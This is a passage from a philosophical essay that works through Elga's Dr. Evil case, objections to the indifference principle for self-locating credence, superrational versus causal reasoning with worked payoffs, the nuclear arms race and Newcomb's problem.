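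Builes argues more directly for the principle in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. If two duplicates are in indistinguishable rooms, it seems arbitrary for either to be more confident that he is in one room than the other. Neither possibility is simpler or explains more, because both rooms are occupied either way. Unequal credences would also produce a strange disagreement. If Dr. Evil were 90 per cent confident that he was Dr. Evil, Dup would be 90 per cent confident of the same thing about himself. Each would then think, on the same evidence, that the other was probably the one facing torture, and neither would have made a mistake that the other could point out. This seems a stronger case for the principle than Elga's derivation, though it assumes that the same evidence can't rationally support different answers.

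### Surrender and the brain race

Elga's advice to surrender can be right even if Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup is well below one half. Suppose that attacking is worth 5 points more to Dr. Evil than surrendering, and that torture is 100 points worse for Dup than good treatment. If p is the credence of the message's recipient that he is Dup, surrendering is better when 100p > 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 4.8 per cent. So someone who thinks the derivation fails should still surrender, unless he is very confident that he is Dr. Evil.

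Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. He could have filled his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as himself, and arranged to torture any of them that surrendered. On reading the message, he would then think that he was probably one of those brains, and he would hold out. The PDF could respond by making more duplicates of its own, and so on. With the payoffs above, and equally bad torture on both sides, the race might go like this:

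| Dr. Evil's brains | PDF's duplicates | Chance that the reader is one of Dr. Evil's brains | Chance that he is one of the PDF's duplicates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% | Surrender |
| 300 | 1 | 99.3% | 0.3% | Hold out |
| 300 | 5,000 | 5.7% | 94.3% | Surrender |
| 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Hold out |

The remaining probability is the chance that the reader of the message is the original Dr. Evil. If the two probabilities are equal, he should refuse to surrender, because the original would rather attack.

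An anonymous referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies, as he does in the teddy bear case, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

It is odd that the fate of the Earth might depend on who makes more brains, but the reasoning is the same as O'Leary's. If he knew that he would wake a thousand times, he should think it very unlikely that this was the first time, and few people would find that disturbing. The brain race is a reason to be uneasy about what the principle would let people do to each other, but it is only weak evidence that the principle is false.

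### Weatherson's objections

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Brian Weatherson identifies a loophole in Elga's principle before he attacks it. Elga states the principle only for completely specified predicaments. Suppose that Dr. Evil hears about a new element whose half-life, as far as he knows, could be any of a continuous range of values. Each complete predicament includes an exact half-life, so he gives each one a credence of zero. These credences are equal, as Elga requires, even if he is certain that he is on the moon. Dr. Evil could therefore escape the brain race by hearing about the element. Weatherson closes the loophole by applying the principle directly to properties such as "being Dr. Evil" and "being Dup".

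He then questions whether feeling alike is a good enough basis for the principle. In one example, a thousand duplicates of a student called Dakota sit in a thousand cells, whose colours change so gradually from green through blue, red and yellow that nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. If Dakota must give equal credence to being in either of any two neighbouring cells, she must give equal credence to being in each of the thousand, including the red ones, although she can see that her walls are green.

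Weatherson doesn't think this problem defeats the principle. Elga could deny that neighbouring cells are indistinguishable, or he could call two predicaments similar only if every predicament indistinguishable from one is also indistinguishable from the other. Builes's version of the principle avoids the problem because it covers only predicaments compatible with a person's evidence, and Dakota's evidence rules out the red cell. Dr. Evil's case doesn't raise the problem, because the PDF has matched Dup's experiences to his exactly.

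Infinitely many duplicates are harder to deal with. In Weatherson's example, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman named Morgan and numbered them 0, 1, 2 and so on. To treat the numbers equally, she must give each a credence of zero, because any positive credence would make the total exceed 1. But infinitely many zeros add up to zero, and she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities.

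Dr. Evil also makes the Morgans immortal and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each has her serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right, and can see neither. Morgan wonders whether the left number is at least as large as the right. If the left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers make this true, so she should be certain that it is false. If the right number is 68, only 68 of the possible left numbers make it false, so she should be certain that it is true. The same reasoning applies to any other numbers, so learning the left number would always convince her that it is false, and learning the right number would always convince her that it is true.

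Builes would rather give up countable additivity, which some mathematicians, notably Bruno de Finetti, have rejected for other reasons. He adds that a defender can also restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many duplicates. Weatherson describes a case that raises a problem for this restriction. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him and rolls again for both, then makes four, and so on until he rolls a six. If he never does, he tortures everyone. Each Odysseus faces a one-in-six chance of torture when he hears the plan. But if the process stops after one, three or seven of them have existed, the fraction tortured is 1, 2/3 or 4/7, and it is always more than half. The restricted principle still applies to each of these finite totals, so Odysseus has good arguments both for putting his chance of torture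 at one in six and for putting it above one half.

These cases are good evidence that the principle can't be combined with everything else people find plausible about probability. They give Dr. Evil little reason to doubt the principle, because he knows that the PDF has made only one duplicate. Infinity causes trouble for many other rules that work well in finite cases.

### Risk and uncertainty

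Weatherson's main theoretical objection does apply to Dr. Evil. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, he distinguishes risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where there isn't. Betting on a fair roulette wheel involves risk, while whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain. In Weatherson's view, Elga treats ignorance about who one is as risk, and so bases a precise guide to action on a lack of evidence.

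Weatherson represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities. The reader could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or 0 to 1. Weatherson uses this approach to reject Elga's verdict on Coma. He compares Al to Jane, who knows nothing about the horses in a race but knows that her neighbour Mack picked one by rolling a fair die. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won. The die used to be a matter of risk for her, but it is now as uncertain as the race. In the same way, Al's coin becomes as uncertain as his identity when he wakes. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10 per cent.

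Builes replies that most ranges are as arbitrary as most single numbers. Nothing favours a range from 0.317 to 0.753 over one from 0.292 to 0.819. The only range that avoids this is 0 to 1, but on the usual interpretation someone with that range can't even be more confident that two plus two is four than that he is in a particular room. This reply is somewhat weaker against a range such as 0.4 to 0.6, which at least treats the two rooms alike, but nothing explains why the range should stop there.

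What Dr. Evil should do depends on the range of probabilities. With the payoffs used above, surrendering is better throughout the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8. The range 0 to 1 includes probabilities that favour each choice, so he needs some other rule to decide. Weatherson's objection therefore threatens Elga's advice only in its most extreme form.

### Externalism about evidence

Elga assumes that two people who can't tell their situations apart have the same evidence. Externalists deny this, because they think a person's evidence depends partly on how he is connected to the world. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that evidence is knowledge. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, this is part of his evidence, and it rules out his being Dup. Dup doesn't have this evidence, although it seems to him that he does.

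Builes answers that his version of the principle is neutral on the issue, since it requires equal credence only between predicaments that a person's evidence leaves open. This protects the principle, but it doesn't show that Dr. Evil should surrender, because an externalist may say that Dr. Evil's evidence leaves only one predicament open.

However, an externalist doesn't have to say this. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers the evening accurately, but he still doesn't seem to know what time it is. He lost that knowledge when he learned that he would wake twice, and Dr. Evil could lose his in the same way when he gets the PDF's message. An externalist who thinks that Dr. Evil keeps his knowledge can advise him to hold out, but Dup will think that the advice is meant for him.

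### Boltzmann brains and bias

More recent work has concentrated on a sceptical problem from cosmology. Some theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, exist for a moment and have random experiences. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers a simplified case in which good science supports a theory that most observers with one's present evidence are Boltzmann brains. Given the indifference principle, one cannot believe both the theory and that one is an ordinary person, so one has to reject the science or conclude that one is probably hallucinating. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga, 2025) argues that the second conclusion only seems to undermine itself. It seems to do so because a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust the physics it seems to remember.

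In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) argued that evidence of countless duplicates doesn't confirm that one is a Boltzmann brain. They also thought that the indifference principle had absurd consequences, but by 2026 they had largely withdrawn this objection. They now accept that two of their arguments rest on questionable assumptions, and that the remaining one shows only that the principle has the sceptical consequences everyone already expected.

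Dogramaci and colleagues explore the alternative of being biased against predicaments in which one is massively deceived. If the reader of the PDF's message gave being Dup a tenth of the weight he gave being Dr. Evil, his credence in being Dup would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With the payoffs above, he should still surrender. If he gave it a hundredth of the weight, his credence would be about 1 per cent, and he should hold out.

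Such a bias causes problems with chance. Suppose that someone lives in a green room on Monday and then dies, and a fair coin determines who is born on Tuesday. If it lands tails, a person is born in another green room. If it lands heads, a person is born in a white room under green light and is deceived about its colour. There is nobody else. On Monday the chance of heads should be 50 per cent, so the two possible Mondays should get equal weight. The Tuesday after tails should get the same weight, but with a ten-to-one bias, the Tuesday after heads gets only a tenth of it. Heads then has 1.1 of the total weight of 3.1, or about 35 per cent, even though the coin is fair. Dogramaci and colleagues can restore the 50 per cent by assigning the missing probability to the possibility that one never exists.

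It is also unclear whether Dup counts as deceived, because the PDF has told him the truth. One definition they find tempting is that people are deceived to the extent that the beliefs their evidence supports are inaccurate. If both men should be 50 per cent confident of being Dr. Evil, their beliefs are equally inaccurate and there is no reason for bias. If both should be 91 per cent confident, Dup's belief is much further from the truth, and the bias looks justified. The definition is therefore consistent with whichever answer one starts with.

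### Does rationality require any particular credence?

Adlam's view is more radical than Weatherson's. She thinks the reader may divide his credence between being Dr. Evil and being Dup in any way he likes, as long as his credences obey the laws of probability. In ordinary cases, people assign equal probabilities because they know or guess something about the process that produces the result, such as the way a die falls. But here there are two men in two places, and no further process determines which of them is "me".

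Adlam argues that in such cases credences only express how much someone cares about each duplicate. In a later summary, *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines seven duplicates who wake with their hair dyed, each a different colour of the rainbow, and have to bet on their own colour. If they want to maximise their total winnings, they should bet as if each colour were equally likely. But if the red-haired one is about to die and can't enjoy her winnings, they might reasonably ignore her and bet as if red were impossible. Rationality doesn't determine which goal they should adopt, and once they have chosen one, there is nothing left to discover about which credences are right.

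This is a good account of how groups of duplicates might bet, but it fits Dr. Evil less well. He doesn't care about other people, but he fears being tortured himself, and if he is Dup, he is the one at risk of torture. That gives him a reason to put some weight on being Dup, even though his indifference to his duplicates might seem, on Adlam's view, to let him give Dup no weight and launch the bomb. It doesn't show that the weight has to be one half.

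## Does the duplicate's matching decision give Dr. Evil a reason not to attack?

The thought "I may be the copy" gives Dr. Evil a reason to surrender. For Dr. Evil as Elga describes him, the thought "the copy will decide as I do" adds nothing to that reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoff depends on what the other does, but Dr. Evil's and Dup's payoffs don't depend on each other's decisions. Dup's control panel isn't connected to anything, so nothing he does can help or hurt Dr. Evil, and the PDF decides how to treat Dup by watching Dup alone. If Dr. Evil had different beliefs or values, though, he would have a reason to care whether Dup's decision matches his own, and in one version it is a reason to attack.

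Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this case in terms of superrationality. Elga and his critics mostly discuss what Dr. Evil should believe. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) comes closest. It works out what identical copies should do when they know they will all decide alike, but it doesn't discuss Dr. Evil. The payoffs and the four cases below are therefore new.

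### Four versions of Dr. Evil

Suppose that if Dr. Evil is the original, a successful attack is worth 100 points to him and surrendering is worth 0. If he is Dup, torture is worth −120 and good treatment is worth 30. When he is unsure which he is, he gives each possibility a credence of one half, as the indifference principle requires.

A causal decision theorist holds the other man's choice fixed. Someone who uses matching reasoning assumes instead that both men will attack or both will surrender, and asks which he would prefer. This stretches Hofstadter's idea a little, because the game isn't symmetric when attacking brings triumph to one man and torture to the other. But both men have the same evidence and face what looks like the same choice, so each can still ask what would happen if both chose alike.

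| Dr. Evil's beliefs and values | CDT | Matching reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure who he is, cares only about himself and his own triumph | Surrender | Surrender |
| Sure he is the original, cares only about himself | Attack | Attack |
| Sure he is the original, cares about Dup as much as himself | Attack | Surrender |
| Unsure who he is, wants the Earth destroyed whoever does it | Surrender | Attack |

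The top row is closest to Elga's story. Attacking is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (−120) = −10, and surrendering is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 30 = 15. The calculation is the same for both kinds of reasoning. The reader of the message, whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, doesn't care what happens to the other. These payoffs make the evil plans much more attractive, relative to torture, than the payoffs used earlier for the brain race, but he should still surrender if he thinks he is more than 40 per cent likely to be Dup.

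The PDF does need the two men to decide alike. It has no power over the real Dr. Evil, so it saves the Earth only if the argument that persuades Dup also persuades him. But neither man needs to think about whether their decisions match when he decides.

If Dr. Evil is sure that he is the original and cares only about himself, attacking is worth 100 and surrendering is worth 0. He may realise that Dup will also attack and be tortured for it, but he doesn't mind, and he has nothing to gain from cooperating.

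### Surrendering for Dup's sake

Now suppose Dr. Evil is still sure he is the original, but minds Dup's torture as much as he would mind his own. Under CDT, he should attack, because he can't change Dup's fate from the moon and attacking gains him 100 points. Under matching reasoning, he should surrender, because the total is 100 − 120 = −20 if both men attack and 0 + 30 = 30 if both surrender.

Surrendering can be better even if the match isn't perfect. If m is the chance that Dup chooses as Dr. Evil does, whichever way Dr. Evil chooses, then attacking is worth 130 − 150m and surrendering is worth 150m − 120. Surrendering is better if m is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

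It is harder to see how Dr. Evil could be so sure of who he is and still expect Dup to match him. If he had proof, such as a letter that addressed him by name, Dup wouldn't have the same proof and might well decide differently. The match is only secure if both men are equally certain that they are Dr. Evil, in which case Dup is wrong. Dup would then surrender out of pity for the duplicate, without realising that he is the duplicate and is saving himself.

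A serious objection to surrendering for this reason is that it does Dup no good. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play about decision theorists, dramatises a similar problem. Professor Evidentia wants to minimise the number of electric shocks given to her visitor, Ms. Neutra. A week earlier, a very accurate device predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. If it predicted a shock, it gave Neutra none, and if it predicted no shock, it gave her twenty. Evidentia therefore reaches for her stun gun. A shock today would be good news, because it would mean that Neutra had almost certainly been spared the twenty, but its only effect would be to hurt her.

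Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week. When she tries to tell Evidentia, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew, she would see no point in shocking anyone. A Dr. Evil who surrenders for Dup's sake is in much the same position. He can think of surrender as kind only while he doesn't know what Dup did, and if he found out, he would attack whatever the answer was.

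This makes matching reasoning look absurd, but another scene in the play does the same for CDT. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is therefore better whatever the outlet predicted. Yet the only people who get shocked are experts like Causey, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

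Elga thinks the two professors face essentially the same choice, so at least one of our reactions must be mistaken. He suspects that people find it hard to believe an ordinary-looking outlet or smoke detector can do what the professors say it does. If he is right, the feeling that Dr. Evil would be surrendering for nothing is weak evidence against matching reasoning, because an equally strong feeling counts against CDT in a story that differs only in its details.

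### Why matching can favour the attack

The most surprising case is in the bottom row of the table. This Dr. Evil fears being tortured himself, but he also fanatically wants the Earth destroyed and doesn't mind which of the two men does it. He can't tell which one he is.

Let q be the probability that the other man attacks. If the fanatic is Dup, he still gets 100 points if the real Dr. Evil destroys the Earth. Under CDT, his options are worth:

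- Attack: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100q − 120) = 50q − 10
- Surrender: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100q + 30) = 50q + 15

Without matching reasoning, surrendering is better by 25 points whatever q is. With matching reasoning, if he attacks, the real Dr. Evil attacks too, so the Earth is destroyed whichever man he is. Attacking is then worth 100 + ½ × (−120) = 40. If he surrenders, the Earth survives, and his only possible gain is good treatment in the lab, which is worth ½ × 30 = 15. Matching reasoning therefore implies that he should attack.

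The two kinds of reasoning differ in how much of the destruction he credits to his own decision. Under CDT, he controls only his own action, and there is a one-in-two chance that he is at the real controls, so the attack is worth 50 points to him. Under matching reasoning, his decision settles what both men do, and one of them is certainly at the real controls, so the attack is worth 100. The threat is worth 75 points either way, because there is a one-in-two chance that he is the man who would be tortured, and the difference between torture and good treatment is 150 points. The threat therefore outweighs the attack under CDT but not under matching reasoning.

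In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) draw a similar distinction. A causal decision theorist who thinks he may be a simulation can influence either the real choice or the simulated one, but not both. According to theories such as FDT, an agent in the same position influences both at once.

This makes it possible to say when the two kinds of reasoning will disagree. In all three versions below, Dr. Evil is unsure who he is:

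| What he cares about | Expected gain from attacking: CDT / matching | Expected loss from attacking: CDT / matching |
|---|---|---|
| His own triumph and his own treatment | 50 / 50 | 75 / 75 |
| The Earth's destruction by either man, and his own treatment | 50 / 100 | 75 / 75 |
| The Earth's destruction by either man, and Dup's treatment whoever he is | 50 / 100 | 75 / 150 |

If Dr. Evil cares only about himself, the duplicate's matching decision makes no difference to whether he should attack. If he and the duplicate want exactly the same things, matching doubles both the gain and the loss, so the advice stays the same. Matching reverses the advice only if he is a fanatic who shares a goal with the duplicate but doesn't count the duplicate's pain as his own.

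This fits a result that Cooper and colleagues describe. When choices are linked only because exact copies make them, the best policy an agent could have adopted in advance is always compatible with CDT, provided the agent divides its credence suitably among its copies. Their model uses a single utility function, so all the copies have the same goals. An agent's uncertainty about which copy it is can then replace much of the appeal to matching choices. It can't do so for the fanatic, because each of the two men who think "I don't want to be tortured" is thinking of himself, so their goals differ.

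Armstrong illustrates this with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things. He also shows how much such differences matter when copies are certain to decide alike. In his version of the Sleeping Beauty problem (one awakening on heads, two on tails), she can buy a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the fair coin landed tails. If she gives all her winnings to a cause she is devoted to, then at a price of £x she loses x on heads and makes 1 − x twice on tails. The policy of buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should pay up to about 67p. If she has the same evidence and her decisions are linked in the same way, but she cares instead about the average welfare of her copies, the gain on tails counts only once. Buying is then worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, so she should pay no more than 50p.

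Under CDT, the fanatic attacks if he thinks the probability that he is Dup is below 40 per cent, while with matching reasoning he attacks if it is below two thirds. The indifference principle puts the probability at 50 per cent, where the two methods disagree. The PDF could raise it by making more duplicates. With two, matching reasoning makes attacking and surrendering equally good. With three, there is a 75 per cent chance that he is a duplicate, so attacking is worth 100 − 90 = 10 and surrendering is worth 22.5. Even with one duplicate, attacking is better only if the chance of a match is above 75 per cent.

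Dr. Evil might try to avoid all this by deciding before the PDF acts that he will never surrender. Armstrong assumes that agents can bind their future selves, except for future copies who have forgotten the commitment or want something different, and he counts selfish copies as wanting different things. This seems right. The evening before, Dr. Evil's own future is safe on the moon, so he has good reason to plan an attack. But the man reading the message the next day may be about to be tortured for a plan that was never meant to benefit him.

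### Two copies who can strike each other

Superrationality matters much more if the copies can affect each other. Suppose Dr. Evil and Dup each have a working battlestation aimed at the other, and each must decide, without communicating, whether to strike or hold fire. Each cares only about himself. With Hofstadter's usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both hold fire and 1 if both strike. If only one strikes, he gets 5 and his victim gets 0.

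This is a twin prisoner's dilemma, so causal decision theorists attack and superrational copies don't. The two men are in the same position, so it no longer matters whether either knows which one he is. Even someone certain that he isn't the copy has a reason not to attack, because the copy will decide as he does.

That advice can change if a lone strike earns far more, say 20 points instead of 5. If the copies have separate dice, then under the formula for mixed strategies each should hold fire with a probability of only 9/16, about 56 per cent. Each can then expect about 6 points, twice what he would get from certain peace, but there is only a 32 per cent chance that neither strikes. Superrational players can therefore choose a considerable risk of war if a lone striker gains enough from it.

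Randomising doesn't help, however, if the copies are so alike that their dice always land the same way. It also helps only if the payoffs of the lone striker and his victim add up to more than 6, the total from peace. If being struck is worth −20, the two payoffs add up to zero, and superrational copies are certain not to strike, even with separate dice. In most real wars with weapons this destructive, the victim's loss would be far larger than the attacker's gain.

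Retaliation changes the game in another way. Suppose that the victim of a lone strike can hit back hard enough to reduce the striker's payoff from 5 to 1:

| | Other holds fire | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Strike** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Striking no longer dominates. If q is the probability that the other man holds fire, holding fire is worth 3q and striking is worth 1, so a causal decision theorist should hold fire if q is above one third. If a first strike also gives no protection, both men end up with 1 whenever either strikes. Holding fire is then never worse than striking, and it is better if there is any chance that the other man holds fire too. Each man now has an ordinary causal reason to hold fire, because striking would bring destruction on himself, and he doesn't need superrationality.

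In the version shown in the table, two men who each expect the other to strike will both strike, although neither wants a war. Hofstadter contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with Wolf's Dilemma, where one person pushing a button ruins the prize for everyone who held back. People defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they hope the other player will choose differently, while in Wolf's Dilemma they push the button because they fear that someone else will. A superrational player who is sure that the other man will do as he does can hold fire without worrying that he will be the only one.

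Retaliation deters only if the would-be striker expects it. A victim who has already lost everything may gain nothing by hitting back, and a causal decision theorist who knew this might not fear him. Hofstadter reprints a 1960 cartoon by Bill Mauldin that shows one way around this problem, which is to make retaliation automatic. Two men each hold a rope that keeps a blade from falling on the other's neck. If one lets go, the blade kills the other man, whose hand goes limp and releases the second blade. Neither man can safely let go, however, and the caption asks how to "turn loose without letting go".

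### The United States and the Soviet Union

The cartoon is about nuclear deterrence, and Hofstadter thought the arms race was the most important example of the problem he was writing about. He called the opposition between the United States and the Soviet Union "colossally blockheaded". He thought their belief systems were almost interchangeable, but the people who held them couldn't see it. The enormous numbers readers sent to his Luring Lottery reminded him of two arsenals so large that even experts couldn't say which was larger. The physicist Victor Weisskopf told him that the world's deepest problems came from its leaders' inability to see such symmetries, such as their failure to accept that the United States was to the Soviet Union what the Soviet Union was to the United States.

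This is largely accurate as a description of the payoffs. Each side would have been safer if both had disarmed than if both kept building, and each feared being the only one to disarm. But superrationality also requires the two sides to reach the same decision for the same reasons, and being in the same position doesn't guarantee that. Hofstadter's twenty friends all received the same letter and still split fourteen to six.

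The two governments were much less alike than his friends were. The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Even when their arsenals were comparable, they had different plans for using them. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States and its NATO allies, who were worried about Soviet tanks and troops in Europe, refused to do the same. Their decisions also came from different political systems, with no shared procedure like the one that links two copies of a person.

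Both countries built up huge arsenals, but each could see much of what the other was building and built more in response. Their similar choices came from causal influence over many rounds, as in Axelrod's tournaments, and not from two isolated players independently reaching the same answer. This repeated interaction also gave both governments a more ordinary reason for restraint, since one side could offer to limit its weapons if the other did, and check whether it had. They had already signed a treaty on this basis in 1972. A government that can reward or punish the other side's next move has less need of an argument designed for people who will never interact again.

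An evidential decision theorist could still argue that American restraint would have been some evidence of Soviet restraint, because the two governments faced similar fears and costs. With Hofstadter's payoffs, that evidence would justify cooperating if the chance of a match were above 71 per cent. But if disarming alone were a catastrophe worth −20 instead of 0, the chance would have to be above 25/27, or about 93 per cent. It is hard to believe anyone in Washington or Moscow could have been that confident.

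Weisskopf's remark also creates a difficulty for Hofstadter. If the leaders couldn't see that their positions were symmetric, they weren't superrational, and superrationality gives nobody a reason to cooperate with people who don't reason that way. It could have given them a reason only once each side had accepted the argument and knew that the other had too. Hofstadter's comparison is more convincing as a plea for the leaders to change how they thought than as advice to either government about what to do in the meantime.

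Hofstadter wrote about ordinary citizens in his story "The Tale of Happiton". A demon rigs up five dice in a small town's bell tower. Each time the bell rings, which is hourly at first, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five will land on seven and release a gas that kills all 20,000 inhabitants. The demon loves postcards, and each one he receives makes the bell ring slightly less often the next day. If everyone spent about half an hour a day writing eight cards, the risk of disaster would fall from about 1 in 12 a year to about 1 in 60. A few children start writing, but nearly everyone else goes back to chores like mowing the lawn. Kathi Hamilton, a bright student, gives up because she thinks a handful of cards from her won't make any difference.

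Kathi has a point if she cares only about herself. Writing eight cards a day on her own would take her nearly 200 hours a year and reduce her own risk of death by about 6 in a million. The superrational reply is that her neighbours are giving up for the same reason, and that all of them, including Kathi, would be far better off if they all wrote. This argument fits the town better than the arms race, because the townspeople are in the same position and have much the same thoughts. But it works only if most of them think alike, and Kathi disagrees about it even with her best friend, Andrea McKenzie, who writes cards every day.

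Anyone in Happiton who cares about the other inhabitants has a simpler reason to write. Even if nobody else joins in, the same eight cards a day reduce the risk for all 20,000 people and save about one life every eight years on average. Hofstadter relies on this kind of reason too when he turns from the story to the real world. He asks about 5 per cent of American adults for an average of fifteen minutes a day, because he thinks a vocal minority of that size can change the national mood. That is a claim about what their efforts would cause, and it could be true even if the other 95 per cent did nothing.

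## Does superrationality recommend taking one box?

In Hofstadter's June 1983 column, Newcomb's problem comes up only when Martin Gardner explains why he can't decide what to do. Whatever Gardner guessed about the other players gave him a reason to choose differently, which they would then anticipate, and so on. He said this was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected. Hofstadter reports the remark without discussing it, and doesn't say in the column whether he would take one box or two.

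Hofstadter's definition of superrationality doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, because superrational players all face the same decision and the Being who fills the boxes isn't deciding which to take. But the argument for cooperating carries over fairly easily if the Being predicts well because he can follow the chooser's reasoning. The chooser can then count on the prediction to match his choice, just as a superrational player counts on the other players to choose as he does, and he does better by taking one box. If the Being predicts well for some other reason, superrationality gives the chooser no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, although EDT may still give him one.

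### Two Newcomb problems side by side

The outcomes in Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each prisoner's million depends on the other leaving his thousand, correspond to Newcomb's as follows:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chooser takes the thousand (T) | He takes both boxes, and the Being expected one | $1,001,000 |
| Neither takes it (R) | He takes one box, as the Being expected | $1,000,000 |
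| Both take it (P) | He takes both boxes, as the Being expected | $1,000 |
| Only the other prisoner takes it (S) | He takes one box, and the Being expected both | $0 |

Two problems can have the same payoffs and still differ, so Lewis also has to show that the other prisoner's choice can serve as a prediction. Newcomb's problem requires only a process whose result can be used to predict what the chooser will do, so a machine could fill the box automatically based on what a replica of the chooser does. The replica doesn't have to be a living person. Lewis would accept beads on an abacus if they represented the chooser in the right way. It doesn't have to be very accurate either. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. Each prisoner's decision is therefore a special case of Newcomb's problem.

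Lewis concludes that one-boxing and cooperating with a like-minded partner are "one opinion in two guises", and so are two-boxing and defecting. He was a two-boxer, and would have defected however alike the prisoners were. Leslie (1991), who held that people can ensure what their doubles do without causing it, thought some of Lewis's points had overwhelming force and complained that Lewis hadn't given in to them. The equivalence can't settle which of them is right, but it makes it harder to justify answering the two problems differently. Someone who accepts Hofstadter's case for cooperating would need a good reason not to take one box.

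Hofstadter's payoffs fit Newcomb's problem less closely than Lewis's do. With Lewis's payoffs, defecting always adds $1,000. With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it adds 2 points if the other player cooperates and 1 if he defects. To reproduce this difference, the Being would have to vary the contents of the normally transparent box too, and that box would have to be opaque because its contents would reveal the prediction. This doesn't affect the dominance argument, but it changes how accurate the Being must be before EDT recommends one-boxing.

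Four years before Lewis, Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma's payoffs as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's. Only one party in Newcomb's problem makes predictions, but Brams supposes that both prisoners can. He treats one as a leader and the other as a follower, and argues that this offers a way out of the dilemma. Brams's follower adjusts his move to what he predicts the leader will do, whereas Hofstadter's superrational players make the same choice because they have followed the same argument, without adjusting to each other.

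### How accurate does the Being have to be?

Let a be the probability that the Being foresaw one-boxing, given that the chooser takes one box, and let b be the probability that he foresaw two-boxing, given that the chooser takes both. Under EDT, the two options are worth:

- One box: $1,000,000 × a
- Both boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − b) + $1,000

One-boxing is better if a + b is more than 1.001, or equivalently if the average of a and b is above 0.5005. Lewis gives the general threshold for this average as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the chooser values a million dollars only ten times as much as a thousand, r is 0.1 and the average has to be above 0.55.

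EDT compares only average payoffs, so it can recommend one-boxing even if the Being usually fails to recognise one-boxers. Suppose he recognises 10 per cent of one-boxers and 95 per cent of two-boxers. Nine in ten one-boxers then get nothing, but one-boxing is still worth $100,000 on average and two-boxing only $51,000, because one-boxers are twice as likely to find the million.

This low threshold shows how far EDT is from superrationality. A superrational player compares only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, so he treats the match as certain. An evidential decision theorist has a reason to leave the $1,000 even if the Being is right only 51 per cent of the time. That accuracy wouldn't show that the Being thinks like the chooser, since he might just have noticed that one-boxers are slightly more likely to wear glasses.

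The threshold also explains why some prisoner's dilemmas don't raise Newcomb's difficulty. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's claim for some dilemmas but not all. Suppose a prisoner is 99 per cent sure that she will leave her thousand and, for unrelated reasons, 99 per cent sure that the other prisoner will leave his. She is then about 98 per cent sure that they will choose alike. But if she surprised herself and took the money, she would learn nothing about his choice. The probability of a match is 99 per cent if she leaves the thousand and 1 per cent if she takes it, which averages to exactly one half. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should take it.

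Lewis had allowed that such cases could still count as versions of Newcomb's problem, but ones in which the rival theories recommend the same choice. They matter more for Hofstadter, who sometimes writes as if players only have to be confident of choosing alike. The prisoner in this example is very confident of that and still has no reason to cooperate. To have one, she would need to expect a match whichever way she chose.

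The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues against Lewis that if the prisoners are sure they will match, they can take only two of the four outcomes seriously, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore makes much the same objection to superrationality. It has some force against the claim that perfect twins face an ordinary dilemma, but little against Lewis, whose argument works for prisoners who match 51 per cent of the time and can take all four outcomes seriously.

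### Sealed envelopes and the opaque box

Hofstadter's closest equivalent to the opaque box is his pile of sealed envelopes. A defector reasons that he can no longer change what is in the envelopes, and a two-boxer reasons the same way about the box. Hofstadter advises cooperating anyway.

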